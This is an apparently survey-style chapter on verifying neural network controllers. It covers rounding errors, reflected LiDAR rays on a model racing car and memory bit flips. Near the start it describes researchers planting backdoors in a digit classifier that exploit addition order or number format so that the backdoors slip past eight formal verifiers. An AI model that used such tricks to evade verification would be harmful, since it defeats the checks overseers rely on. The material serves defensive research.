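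They prove that a theoretically sound verifier need not be practically sound. Many verifiers account for their own rounding errors with interval arithmetic, rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Suppose such a verifier runs on the three-digit computer and calculates 100 − 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. No step requires rounding, so the verifier concludes that the sum is exactly 0.8 and that the fan always runs. This is true of the exact network but false of a controller that adds each 0.4 to 100 before subtracting 100, because each addition rounds back to 100 and the final result is 0.

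If the verifier adds the numbers in the same order as the controller, it gets an interval from 0 to 2, which contains the controller's result. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is always practically sound when the order is fixed and the verifier uses the same order, number format and rounding. If the order is unknown, the verifier has to find the one that gives the lowest result. They suspect that this problem is NP-hard, and they show that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't solve it. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because its proof would still cover only the exact network.

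To test existing verifiers, they built backdoors into a network that recognises handwritten digits. One unit computes a sum like the one above, whose result depends on the number format or the order of additions. For certain results, the unit activates a part of the network that makes almost every answer wrong. One of the resulting networks classified 98.11% of the test images correctly on a graphics processor when it received ten images at a time, but only 0.11% when it received them one at a time.

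They ran eight verifiers on the first 100 test images. A verifier passed if it certified none of the images as safe, because the backdoor could change the answer for every one of them.

| The backdoor reacts to | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| the number format | none | all eight |
| the order of additions, easy version | all eight | none |
| the order of additions, harder version | DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | MIPVerify, MN-BAB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
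| the order of additions, hardest version | none | all eight |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four passes on the harder version to luck. Those verifiers may have used wider intervals or a different order, which happened to include the dangerous result. The verifiers that failed include β-CROWN, one of the algorithms behind *α,β-CROWN*, which won VNN-COMP.

These networks were deliberate attacks, and the hardest backdoor never activated in any of the eight computing environments tested. The researchers argue that a verifier should still detect it, because it is very hard to list every order of addition that a complex system might use. This standard seems too strict for a PLC, where the order can be read from the program. In the cooling tower program, two nested loops add the products for each unit one by one and then add a constant. A verifier could follow this order exactly, but none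 of the eight verifiers takes the deployed program's order into account.

### Checking the C code

One way to close the gap is to verify the program's code, as PLCverif does. The code specifies the number format and the order of operations, so the proof takes both into account. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show why this matters with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

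SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never falls as x rises. With 32-bit numbers, it equals 0.9375 at x = 15 but falls to 0.93749994 when x rises to about 15.000003. A proof that relies on the function never falling would therefore not hold for the program.

To test whether existing program checkers can handle such code, they assembled 912 verification problems in C with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Eight checkers had 15 minutes of processor time per problem. On average, a checker answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% wrongly.

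| Checker | Correct | False alarms | False proofs | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

Manino and colleagues also help to develop ESBMC, but they tested its existing competition version without changes. CBMC, the checker used at CERN, solved the most problems and raised the most false alarms. Many of these false alarms were on programs that call mathematical functions, such as the exponential, whose code the checkers did not have. When the researchers supplied that code, CBMC gave almost no wrong answers on these programs. A false alarm is also less dangerous than a false proof, and the CERN team guarded against false alarms by testing PLCverif's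 counterexamples on the original PLC code.

Size is a bigger obstacle. Of the problems, 296 involve networks trained for control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or docking a spacecraft. These networks have two layers of 64 to 256 units, while the CERN network has 32 hidden units in total. CBMC solved 80 of the 296, and the other seven checkers solved none. Progress has also been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC raised its correct answers from 162 to 231 but gave ten wrong ones. The 2026 version gave no wrong answers but only 114 correct ones.

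The translation into C also gave a hint of how often arithmetic matters in networks that nobody has tampered with. Verifiers that assume exact arithmetic had found counterexamples for 208 of the problems. For two of these problems, or about 1%, Manino and colleagues could not reproduce any of the counterexamples in the C program. We can't tell from this how many proofs would fail to hold for that program.

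### Adding a margin for rounding

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, keeps the proof about the exact network and adds a bound on the rounding. The method applies to networks that choose among several answers. Let m(x) be the margin, meaning the gap between the highest score and a rival score at input x, and let L be a limit on how fast this margin can change as the input changes. In exact arithmetic, no input within a distance ε of x lets the rival win if

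m(x) > L·ε.

With rounding, the condition becomes

m̂(x) − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where m̂(x) is the margin that the computer obtains. E₁ bounds its rounding error at x, and E₂ bounds the rounding error at any input within ε of x. The proof needs both because L applies only to the exact network. It goes from the computed margin at x to the exact margin there, then to the exact margin at the nearby input, and finally to the computed margin at that input.

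The two bounds come from a standard result about sums. Apart from a tiny term for numbers very close to zero, the rounding error in a sum of n products is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of their absolute values),

with u = 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. A unit in the later hidden layers of the cooling tower network adds eight products. If their absolute values total 100, the sum is off by at most about 0.00005. Murray then tracks how such errors grow from layer to layer. The formula holds for every order of addition, so the engineers only have to know the number format.

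To show that the extra terms are necessary, Murray tested an earlier certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which calculates in exact fractions and comes with a machine-checked proof of its code. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for values of ε up to about 0.000002, and none at the usual values, between 0.141 and 0.3. The exact proof may well hold in practice for ordinary networks, but the certifier cannot check this.

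Murray then altered the network for handwritten digits by adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and making the output layer cancel the effect, the same trick as adding and subtracting 100 in the fan example. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the exact certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of these, the search found an image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. For a network that classifies small colour photographs, a similar change led to 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued. The true numbers may be higher, since the search could have missed some.

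The certifier with the added margin rejected all the false certificates from these tests. For the ordinary digit network, the margin lowered the share of certified images from 95.74% to 95.50%. For the photographs, the share fell from 46.12% to 18.90%. Measuring the rounding errors by also running the network with 64-bit numbers raised the share to 32.95%. Each check took a few milliseconds on a laptop. For comparison, Murray ran GPUPoly, another verifier that allows for 32-bit rounding. On four of five networks, GPUPoly verified at most 0.02% of the images.

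Murray's certifier approves nothing with 16-bit numbers. The method also assumes that the activation function itself doesn't round, which is true of ReLU but not of a softmax. Each certificate covers only the neighbourhood of a single input, so certifying a cooling tower's whole operating range would take many. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the Python program that applies it does not.

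### When every component works

A processor that keeps three digits rounds 100.4 to 100, as its designers intended. An inspection would find no defect, and a fault model that lists stuck sensors and changed memory bits would not include rounding. Yet rounding can still make a proof fail if the proof assumes that a computer working as intended calculates exactly. This assumption is widespread. Murray lists *α,β-CROWN*, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic both for the network and for their own calculations.

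The running program computes a slightly different function from N, the network in the loop equation. Engineers can put the program's function into the equation, as checkers of C code do, or keep N and let its output vary within a bound, as they do for sensor noise. The second approach takes far less computation and works whenever the scores being compared are not too close. For example, if rounding can shift each of two scores by at most 0.00005, a proof that one exceeds the other by more than 0.0001 also holds for the program.

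The danger from rounding depends on the command. An error in the sixth decimal place of a fan speed is harmless. Rounding can change which mode the network chooses, but in an ordinary network this happens only when two scores are almost equal, and then either mode may cool the water well enough. The defects in CERN's preliminary network were probably more serious, and they don't seem to come from rounding, since tools with different number types also found them. Rounding matters more if an attacker can choose the weights, because large terms that cancel in exact arithmetic can make the program misbehave without affecting the proof.

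## A racing car: when the distance sensor misreads

Rounding usually changes a controller's output only slightly, but a sensor can be wrong by several metres. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, verified neural network controllers for a small racing car and then used them to drive it along a real corridor. This was an early test of how such proofs carry over to a real vehicle. In many of the runs, the car hit a wall after its distance sensor gave a wrong reading.

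### The car, the sensor model and the proof

The car is a one-tenth scale model that drives along 1.5 m wide corridors joined by right-angled turns. It runs at constant throttle and reaches about 2.4 m/s. Ten times a second, a neural network chooses a steering angle of up to 15 degrees to either side. The network's only input comes from a LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with laser rays in many directions. A full scan has 1,081 rays, and a ray that meets nothing within 5 m gives a reading of 5 m.

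In the proof, geometry takes the place of the scanner. If the car is a distance d from a wall and a ray meets that wall at an angle φ, the reading is

d / sin φ.

In the middle of the corridor d is 0.75 m, so a ray at 46 degrees to the wall reads 1.04 m. Rays nearly parallel to a wall are harder to handle because a small uncertainty about the car's heading causes a large uncertainty about the network's input. At 11.5 degrees the reading is 3.76 m, and it rises to 4.12 m if the car turns one degree away from the wall.

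The model also has to determine which wall each ray hits. Near a corner, a ray may hit either of two walls, depending on the car's exact position, and the verifier must follow both cases. Ivanov and colleagues note that the work grows exponentially with the number of rays.

They trained the networks by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries steering commands in a simulator and earns points for not crashing. They also deducted points for sharp steering, because smooth controllers are easier to verify. The two training methods were DDPG and its later refinement TD3, which makes training more stable. Each method produced six networks that read 21 rays, three with two layers of 64 units and three with two layers of 128.

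The safety claim is that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the corridor stays at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 seconds, which is long enough to turn the first corner. The team's tool, Verisig, splits the starting range into narrow pieces and computes reachable sets forwards from each one. It verified the claim for seven of the twelve controllers and ran out of time on four, and the software crashed on the remaining one.

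Verisig could handle about 40 rays at most, less than 4% of a full scan, and even then it failed to finish two of the 100 pieces. The networks took only about a tenth of the computing time, and the rest went into the model of the car and especially of its sensor.

### Driving in the real corridor

The real corridor had the same dimensions as the model, but some of its surfaces were reflective. When a ray bounces off such a surface and does not return, the scan shows no obstacle in that direction, so a wall 1 m away can read as 5 m.

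Ivanov and colleagues tested each controller ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the corridor unmodified. They counted a run as safe if the car didn't hit a wall within 7 seconds, a weaker requirement than staying 0.3 m away from the walls. The table adds up their results by training method and by whether Verisig had verified the controller.

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
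|---|---|---|
| DDPG, verified (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, not verified (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, verified (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, not verified (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All verified (7) | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| All not verified (5) | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

One verified controller went from nine safe runs out of ten with the surfaces covered to none with them uncovered. This doesn't refute its proof, which assumes a corridor where every ray measures the true distance to a wall. Even with the surfaces covered, the car crashed in 11 of 120 runs, which the team attributes to misreadings it could not eliminate.

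### Did verification predict safe driving?

In the runs with covered surfaces, verified controllers were safe 91% of the time and unverified ones 90%. This difference is too small to support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification is "strongly correlated with safe performance". The unverified controllers may also be safe, even though the tool failed to prove it. The results do suggest that the sensor model is fairly accurate when nothing reflects, because controllers trained and verified in the model mostly worked in the corridor.

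With the surfaces uncovered, verified controllers were safe in 67% of runs and unverified ones in 58%, but this difference comes from the training method. Five of the seven verified controllers were trained with TD3, and TD3 controllers were safe in 54 of 60 runs, compared with 22 of 60 for DDPG. Verified and unverified TD3 controllers did equally well. The verified DDPG controllers did much worse than the unverified ones, with 10% safe runs against 50%, but there were only two of them, too few to conclude that verification picks out bad controllers.

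How easily a controller can be verified may be more informative than whether the proof succeeds. Verisig first divided the starting range into pieces 0.5 cm wide and switched to narrower ones when a proof failed. The team suggests that a controller that needs narrower pieces is more sensitive to its inputs. This is plausible, since a network that reacts strongly to small changes would produce large reachable sets and might also swerve when a ray goes missing. The five controllers verified at 0.5 cm were safe in 45 of 50 uncovered runs, and the two that needed 0.2 cm were safe in 2 of 20. But the first five were all trained with TD3 and the other two with DDPG, so these runs can't separate the effect of sensitivity from that of the training method. Two more DDPG controllers, which Verisig could not verify even with 0.1 cm pieces, were each safe in eight of ten runs.

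Simulating the misreadings gave a better forecast. The team took four controllers and removed five random rays around the corner, roughly as in a scan that had led to a real crash. The controllers were safe in 24, 51, 75 and 83% of the simulated runs, and had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 out of ten runs in the uncovered corridor. The worst controller had passed verification, but the second worst had not. The team also tried two methods of training a network to cope with missing rays, but neither succeeded.

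### Whether a reflected ray is a fault

Ivanov and colleagues call the missing rays "LiDAR faults". If a component fault is a departure from intended behaviour, whether these are faults depends on how one states the intended behaviour. A reflected ray is a fault if the scanner is supposed to report the distance to the nearest obstacle. But if the scanner is supposed to time the returning light and report 5 m when none returns, it worked as intended, and an inspection would find nothing to repair.

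The scanner also had hardware problems, which made the team discard the rays at the edges of the scan and use only those within 115 degrees of straight ahead. A replacement scanner would presumably have restored the edge rays, but it would still have lost the same reflected rays in that corridor.

Engineers often protect a system from component faults by adding a second component, on the assumption that both rarely fail at once. But two scanners of the same type, side by side, would probably lose many of the same rays, because the wall causes the loss. Reflections also recur whenever the car passes the same surface at the same angle, so a failure rate per hour of operation describes them badly. It therefore seems better to count a reflection as an error in the sensor model h, much like the rounding that a proof in exact arithmetic leaves out. The car industry has separate standards for such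 sensor limitations and for malfunctions.

When the model doesn't match the corridor, either one can be changed. Covering the surfaces changed the corridor and raised the number of safe runs from 76 to 109 out of 120. That works in a laboratory corridor but not on public roads.

### Learning where the reflections are

Proofs often allow for sensor noise by assuming a limit on it. In an example from *Vehicle* (2024), a car's position sensor is never off by more than 0.25 units on a road 6 units wide. For the racing car, *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) adds uniform random noise to each of the 21 rays.

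A reflection leaves most rays correct and changes a few by metres, so small errors on every ray don't represent it well. An error limit wide enough to include reflections would let every ray read anything between the true distance and 5 m, and such readings would give the network almost no information about the walls. One could instead allow any five of the 21 rays to go missing, but that gives 20,349 combinations for a single scan, and the combination can change ten times a second.

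Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, avoid both problems by learning where reflections occur. For each scan in 115 of the recorded corridor runs, they estimated the car's position, calculated the ideal readings there and marked every ray whose real reading was too far from the ideal one. They then trained a network to predict the marked rays from the car's position, its heading and the ideal scan. The sensor model sets the rays this network predicts to the maximum reading and leaves the others unchanged.

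They call these disturbances adversarial noise, by which they mean large errors that appear and disappear abruptly as the car moves, not a deliberate attack. Blur in a camera image, by contrast, changes gradually, and a network can generate it directly. A network that generated reflected readings directly would also produce values between the true distance and 5 m. Those values never occur, and including them would make the proof harder, so their network only decides which rays to replace.

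The team also added a small network that cleans up each scan before the controller receives it. The proof covers the whole loop, including the learned reflections and the clean-up network. For one of the TD3 controllers, it shows that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm range gets around the first corner without crashing.

This proof took far more computation than the original. Verisig had verified the same controller without reflections in 40 pieces, which took about 3.7 days of computing in total. With reflections, the proof needed 8,236 pieces, most of them only 0.025 mm wide. Each took about three hours, for a total of 2.8 years of computing, though the team ran many in parallel. The main reason for the increase is that every ray that may or may not reflect, and so go missing, creates another case to follow.

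The guarantee also holds only if the car starts at a fixed distance from the far wall and points exactly along the corridor. More importantly, the network that predicts reflections may be wrong. The version used in the proof predicted all 21 rays correctly in 87% of scans. Waite and colleagues measured this on the training runs because they had too few to hold any back for testing. A larger version got every scan right, but larger networks are harder for Verisig to handle.

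They also simulated all twelve controllers with the learned reflections and without the clean-up network. The table shows the share of safe runs for the four controllers from the missing-ray simulation.

| Controller | Verified without reflections | Real corridor, uncovered | Simulation, five random rays missing | Simulation, learned reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 units, no. 1 | yes | 0% | 24% | 16% |
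| DDPG, 128 units, no. 2 | no | 40% | 51% | 88% |
| TD3, 64 units, no. 1 | yes | 90% | 75% | 64% |
| TD3, 128 units, no. 1 | yes | 90% | 83% | 95% |

The learned model clearly separates the best controllers from the worst one, but it badly underestimates crashes for the second controller, which crashed in six of ten real runs and only 12% of simulated ones. For these four controllers, removing five random rays matched the real results better, with an average error of 14 percentage points against the learned model's 24. The learned model was fairly close for most of the other eight. Ten real runs per controller are too few for precise comparisons, but the 48-point error on the second controller is unlikely to be due to chance.

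Waite and colleagues write that all twelve controllers had passed the original verification, which conflicts with the earlier results, in which seven passed. They left testing the clean-up network on the real car to future work, so nobody has yet checked whether this proof predicts safe driving in the corridor better than the first one did.

### Limiting the error in the position estimate

Many controllers steer by an estimate of the vehicle's position and heading instead of raw scans. A proof about such a controller can leave out the sensor and bound only the error in the estimate, as Lin and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft and the rover.

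For a neural network controller, the method has two stages. First, for each possible state of the vehicle, a network verifier computes the range of commands the network might give for any estimate within the error limit. The second stage searches backward from the collision states, on the assumption that the network always gives the worst command in that range.

The error limit can change over time. The rover is modelled on a NASA concept for driving on the Moon at night, and it estimates its position from camera images, which get worse in the dark. In the model, the position error can grow by 0.1 m per second in each direction and the heading error by about 1.1 degrees per second until the rover turns on its headlights, which resets both to zero. The lights use a lot of energy, so Lin and colleagues calculated for each state how long the rover can safely drive without them. They turned the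 result into a rule that switches the lights on and restores the proof's assumption before its failure can cause a collision.

The method can also help to choose a controller. For the taxiing aircraft, the researchers found values for the steering formula's two parameters that keep the aircraft safe under error limits too wide for the original values.

The researchers argue that a limit on the estimation error can describe any sensor if the limit is large enough. This may not help much with reflections. If missing rays could shift the racing car's estimated position by 0.75 m, the estimate might place a car in the middle of the corridor against a wall, and probably no controller could be proved safe. The approach needs an estimator whose errors stay small even when some rays are wrong, and someone has to justify the limit on those errors. For the rover, the researchers assume how the error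 grows rather than measuring it, and their analysis covers only five seconds. They leave richer models of the sensor and the estimator to future work.

### A guarantee for 95% of runs

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) calculates the error limits from data for a simulated version of the racing car. A neural network reads 21 rays and estimates how far the car is from its planned path in position and heading. A filter then compares these estimates with 2,000 simulated guesses of where the car might be. The errors are largest near the corner, so a single limit for the whole track would be needlessly wide on the straights. The team therefore divides the track into regions, nine in the main example, and gives each its own limit.

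To find the limit for a region, they record the largest error in that region for each of N simulated runs and sort these N numbers. If a share α of future runs may exceed the limit, they choose the number at position

(N + 1)·(1 − α), rounded up.

With 1,000 runs and α = 1%, the limit is the 991st smallest value. A new run from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it exceeds the limit with probability at most 1%. The α values for all regions add up to 5%, so a new run stays within every limit with probability at least 95%. A reachability tool can then treat the limits as worst cases.

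The proof guarantees, with a probability of at least 95%, that the car stays at least 20.95 cm from the walls for 50 steps, or five seconds. The original safety claim was 30 cm. In 2,000 further simulated runs, the errors stayed within the limits 97.5% of the time. The proof took 212.5 hours, even though the tool merged similar cases whenever there were more than 300. Allowing only 25 cases cut the time to 49.3 hours but reduced the distance the team could prove to 9 cm.

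The 95% applies to runs that resemble the simulated ones. A corridor with different walls could produce larger errors, and the calculation would not detect this. The 95% also allows up to one run in twenty to exceed the limits, which would be far too many for a real car, though exceeding a limit doesn't necessarily lead to a crash. The controller is a simple rule that always steers fully left or fully right. The neural network is in the estimator, and the proof takes the estimator's errors from the data without analysing the network.

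### Warning of a crash instead of ruling it out

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) monitor the car as it drives instead of trying to prove that it is safe when rays are missing. Their program runs alongside one of the original DDPG controllers, predicts the car's path for the next five steps and raises an alarm if the car is about to come too close to a wall. It widens its safety margin after overly optimistic predictions and narrows it after good ones. The team also retrains the predictor on situations it got wrong.

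The team tested the monitor in simulation with three or five missing rays and with added noise. With five rays missing, a plain predictor without a safety margin caught only 48% of the coming violations, and the full method caught more. The full method's theoretical guarantee holds for any kind of disturbance, but only as an average over time. With the team's settings, the margin should be wide enough in 90% of steps in the long run, but the theorem guarantees only about 80% over a single run of 200 steps.

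The monitor also receives the car's true position and an exact map of the walls, which the simulator provides even when the scanner misreads. A real car that navigates by LiDAR alone would have to estimate its position from the scan with the missing rays, so it would need another sensor for the monitor to work as tested.

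## Memory errors: checking a network whose weights may change

Unlike a reflection, which changes a network's input, a memory error changes the network itself. Radiation, heat, ageing hardware and failed writes can cause bit flips, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or a stored 1 becomes a 0. After a bit flip in a stored weight, the car or aircraft is no longer running the network that was trained, and none of the proofs described so far apply to the altered network.

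### What one bit can do

To save memory, engineers often store each weight as an 8-bit integer and multiply it by a fixed step when the network runs. In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the step for each layer is its largest weight divided by 127. If the largest weight is 1.27, the step is 0.01, and the integer 5 represents a weight of 0.05.

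Computers usually store such integers in two's complement, where the first bit counts for −128 and the other seven for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The integer 5 is 00000101. If the last bit flips, the integer becomes 4 and the weight falls to 0.04, which will rarely matter. If the first bit flips, the integer becomes −128 + 5 = −123 and the weight becomes −1.23.

A bit flip can do far more damage to a 32-bit floating-point weight than to an 8-bit one. Eight of the 32 bits store the exponent of a power of two. If the top exponent bit of 0.5 flips, the number grows by a factor of 2¹²⁸, to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (Fuengfusin and Tamukoh, 2024) points out that the same flip turns 1.0 into infinity. A flip in an 8-bit weight changes it by at most 128 steps, slightly more than the largest weight in its layer.

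A single bit flip in a weight can still change a decision. Zhang and colleagues give an example with 4-bit weights. The last hidden layer outputs 0 and 1, from which the network computes scores of 0 for the first answer and −0.14 for the second, so it outputs the first. One of the weights used to compute the second score is stored as −1, or 1111 in binary. If its first bit flips, the stored value becomes 7, the second score rises to 1, and the network outputs the second answer.

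### Every input and every allowed flip

With the allowed flips as the fault model Φ and N_φ as the altered network, the open-loop property becomes

for every φ in Φ and every x in X, N_φ(x) lies in A.

Zhang and colleagues describe Φ by two numbers: at most m weights or biases change, and at most n bits flip in each.

The number of cases grows quickly. A network with 10,000 8-bit weights has 80,000 bits, so there are 80,000 single flips, about 3.2 billion pairs and about 85 trillion triples. For K weights of Q bits each, the number of altered networks with m changed weights is

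C(K, m) · ( C(Q, 1) + … + C(Q, n) )^m,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 weights and biases. If up to four bits of one 8-bit weight may flip, each weight has 162 altered values, which makes about 2.2 million networks. At one second per network, checking them one by one would take 25 days.

### Checking many altered networks at once

Zhang and colleagues' tool, BFAVerifier, replaces a weight with an interval that contains every value it could have after the allowed flips. In the 4-bit example, a single flip can turn −1 into −2, −3, −5 or 7. The interval from −5 to −1 contains the first three and the original −1. For any weight in that interval, the second score lies between −0.71 and −0.14, so one calculation shows that the network still gives the first answer in all four cases. The tool treats 7 separately because an interval that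 contains both negative and positive weights gives much looser bounds.

For larger networks, the tool encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines, as the verifiers for ACAS Xu do, and adjusts the lines to allow for the uncertain weight. If the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the interval of possible weights in two. For instance, an 8-bit weight of 5 can become 1, 4, 7, 13, 21, 37, 69 or −123. The tool first checks the interval from 1 to 69, then if necessary 1 to 21 and 37 to 69, and so on down to single values.

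This first stage is sound but incomplete, partly because an interval also contains values that no flip can produce. A second stage encodes the weights that the first could not verify as a mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear inequalities in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. Each altered value of each remaining weight gets one such variable, and exactly one of them must be 1. A commercial solver searches for an input and a flip that together violate the requirement. For ReLU networks this stage is exact, so it ends with a proof or a counterexample unless it runs out of time.

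Flips are easier to handle exactly than weights that can drift continuously, as they might in analog hardware. Once the solver has picked a flip, every weight is a constant again and each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Zhang and colleagues prove that verification against flips is NP-complete, the same complexity that Katz and colleagues had shown for ordinary networks. If the weights can take any value in a range, each unit multiplies unknown weights by unknown inputs, so the formula is no longer linear. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that verification then belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe is harder than NP. This is true even if the ranges are narrow and the network has no ReLU units, although verifying a network without ReLU units is easy when the weights are fixed.

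### How much could be proved

Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on 8-bit versions of the ACAS Xu networks and on networks that recognise handwritten digits. They used retrained ACAS Xu networks because the bounding method their tool built on could prove few of the properties for the originals. They kept only the 55 combinations of network and property in which the property held without flips, and checked each with up to one, two and four flipped bits in a single weight, with a time limit of one hour per check.

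| Networks | Weights and biases | Checks | Proved | Counterexample | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, six layers of 50 units | 13,305 | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
| Digits, three or five layers of 10 to 50 units, one flip, exact image | 8,280 to 52,460 | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| Digits, three layers of 100 units | 109,700 | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| Digits, five layers of 100 units | 129,900 | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |

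The second row covers only 8-bit networks. The last two rows cover 4-bit and 8-bit networks with up to four bit flips in one weight. Most of these checks also let every pixel vary slightly.

For ACAS Xu, the tool proved 8% of the checks and refuted 81%. In each refuted case, changing one weight broke a property that the intact network satisfied. Thirteen of the 14 proofs concerned property 10, which requires a "clear of conflict" advisory when the intruder is far away. For property 3, where the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the tool refuted 100 of 102 checks.

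The digit networks did better, probably because each of their checks covers one image and at most its close neighbours. An ACAS Xu property covers a range of encounters, and a single encounter where two scores are close can provide a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that larger networks are more robust. The 100-unit networks support this, but the smaller ones fit the pattern less well. All 20 images passed with five layers of 30 units, but all 20 failed with five layers of 50 units.

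On average, the first stage cleared between 98% and 99.9% of the ACAS Xu weights and biases as individually harmless, depending on the property. That left between about a dozen and a few hundred that might be dangerous. Zhang and colleagues suggest protecting only these, which would take far fewer resources than protecting the whole memory. This may be the most practical use of the tool, since a list of weights to protect is useful even when the proof fails.

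The first stage took about six minutes per ACAS Xu check, and from 12 minutes to more than half an hour for the networks with 100 units per layer. To measure how much time the intervals save, Zhang and colleagues also checked a sample of weights in all their 8-bit digit networks by altering one value at a time. This took 488 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 14.8 hours with intervals, and the two methods cleared nearly the same weights. The largest networks in this comparison had about 6 million weights, but the team tested only hundreds of them.

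### One weight, one decision

The proofs allow only one weight to change. An ACAS Xu network has 88.5 million pairs of weights, and Zhang and colleagues leave grouping them efficiently to future work. A flipped bit stays flipped until the computer writes the weight again, so flips can accumulate during a long trip, and the proof no longer applies once a second weight changes. An operator could reload the weights from a safe copy often enough that a second flip between reloads is very unlikely. The proof would then depend on an estimate of how often flips occur.

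The team also did not try to handle 32-bit floating-point weights. They argue that a single bit flip can almost always break such a network, so testing is more informative than verification. Few useful properties will hold if a flip can change a weight to 10³⁷.

All these checks are open-loop. A control envelope, the set of allowed actions used for the highway car, could extend them to the whole loop. If the intact network and every altered network in the fault model were shown to take only allowed actions, the car would stay safe whichever of them was running, even if the flip happened mid-trip. Zhang and colleagues did not attempt this. It would first need a better network, because the intact highway networks already failed the check.

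### Injecting faults and counting failures

Most research on memory errors measures failure rates instead of proving anything. Researchers flip random bits in a running network and count how often its answer changes. This works for much larger networks than proof does, and it shows which bits matter most.

In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) tested three standard image classifiers with 32-bit weights by flipping one random bit in one random weight. They looked only at images that the intact network classified correctly. The flip caused a wrong answer in 1.8 to 2.4% of cases, depending on the network, and more than 99% of these errors came from flips of the top exponent bit. A random flip hits that bit one time in 32, so flipping it caused a wrong answer more than half the time.

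Their protection, called activation range supervision, works because such flips produce enormous numbers. The researchers ran the intact networks on training images and recorded the largest value at selected points in each network. In one of the networks, these maxima ranged from about 1 to 45, so a value of 10³⁷ is easy to spot. They then added checks that compare each value with the recorded limits and replace any value outside them. Between 98.9% and 99.7% of the wrong answers caused by a flipped weight triggered at least one check.

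In a harder test, Geissler and colleagues flipped ten bits at once, all of them sign or exponent bits. Without protection, at least half of the answers were wrong. Setting every out-of-range value to zero lowered the error rate to about 1% or less. These figures leave out runs in which a calculation produced infinity or an undefined result. When the ten flipped bits were in weights, that happened for 22% of images in one network and 26% in another, and the range checks did not reduce it. The team assumes that the system detects such results and switches to a fallback.

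They also tested images from traffic cameras and counted an error as critical if the network mistook a road user for something less vulnerable, such as a pedestrian for background. The checks reduced critical errors about as much as errors overall. This matters because a low error rate would mean little if most of the remaining errors were dangerous.

Range checks are less suitable for 8-bit networks, because a flip there can't make a weight much larger than the others in its layer. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *DeepDyve*, show an 8-bit classifier in which the largest value stayed within the normal range in every failure they examined. They instead run a much smaller network alongside the main one and repeat the main calculation whenever the two disagree. They measured risk by counting errors, weighted by how harmful each one is. In tests on four sets of images, their method removed up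 to 90% of this risk and added about 10% more computation. It works only if the fault is gone by the second run. That is a reasonable assumption for a brief disturbance in the processor, but a flipped bit in a stored weight would produce the same wrong answer again.

These results are all measured rates, which become useful for functional safety when combined with how often flips occur. DeepDyve cites a limit of 10 failures per billion hours from ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. If one flip in a hundred still caused a failure despite the protection, flips could occur at most once every million hours. That one-in-a-hundred rate would have to come from a test that resembles the real hardware, where flips may not be spread evenly over all bits.

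### Why an average can mislead

*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Dangarikar and Merkel, August 2026) shows how much can depend on which weights fail. Dangarikar and Merkel trained a small network with three convolutional layers to recognise handwritten digits. They also trained it on deliberately altered images, so that small changes to an image would not cause the network to misread the digit, and pruned it by removing between 20% and 80% of its smallest weights. Then they set a growing share of the remaining weights to zero, as if their memory cells were stuck.

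| Weights removed by pruning | Accuracy without faults | Accuracy with 40% of weights stuck at zero |
|---|---|---|
| none | 98.4% | 70.4% ± 31.1 |
| 20% | 98.4% | 80.9% ± 13.8 |
| 40% | 98.3% | 93.6% ± 1.4 |
| 60% | 98.4% | 89.1% ± 7.0 |
| 80% | 98.3% | 72.4% ± 17.0 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over five runs. With 80% of the weights stuck at zero, every version was close to guessing.

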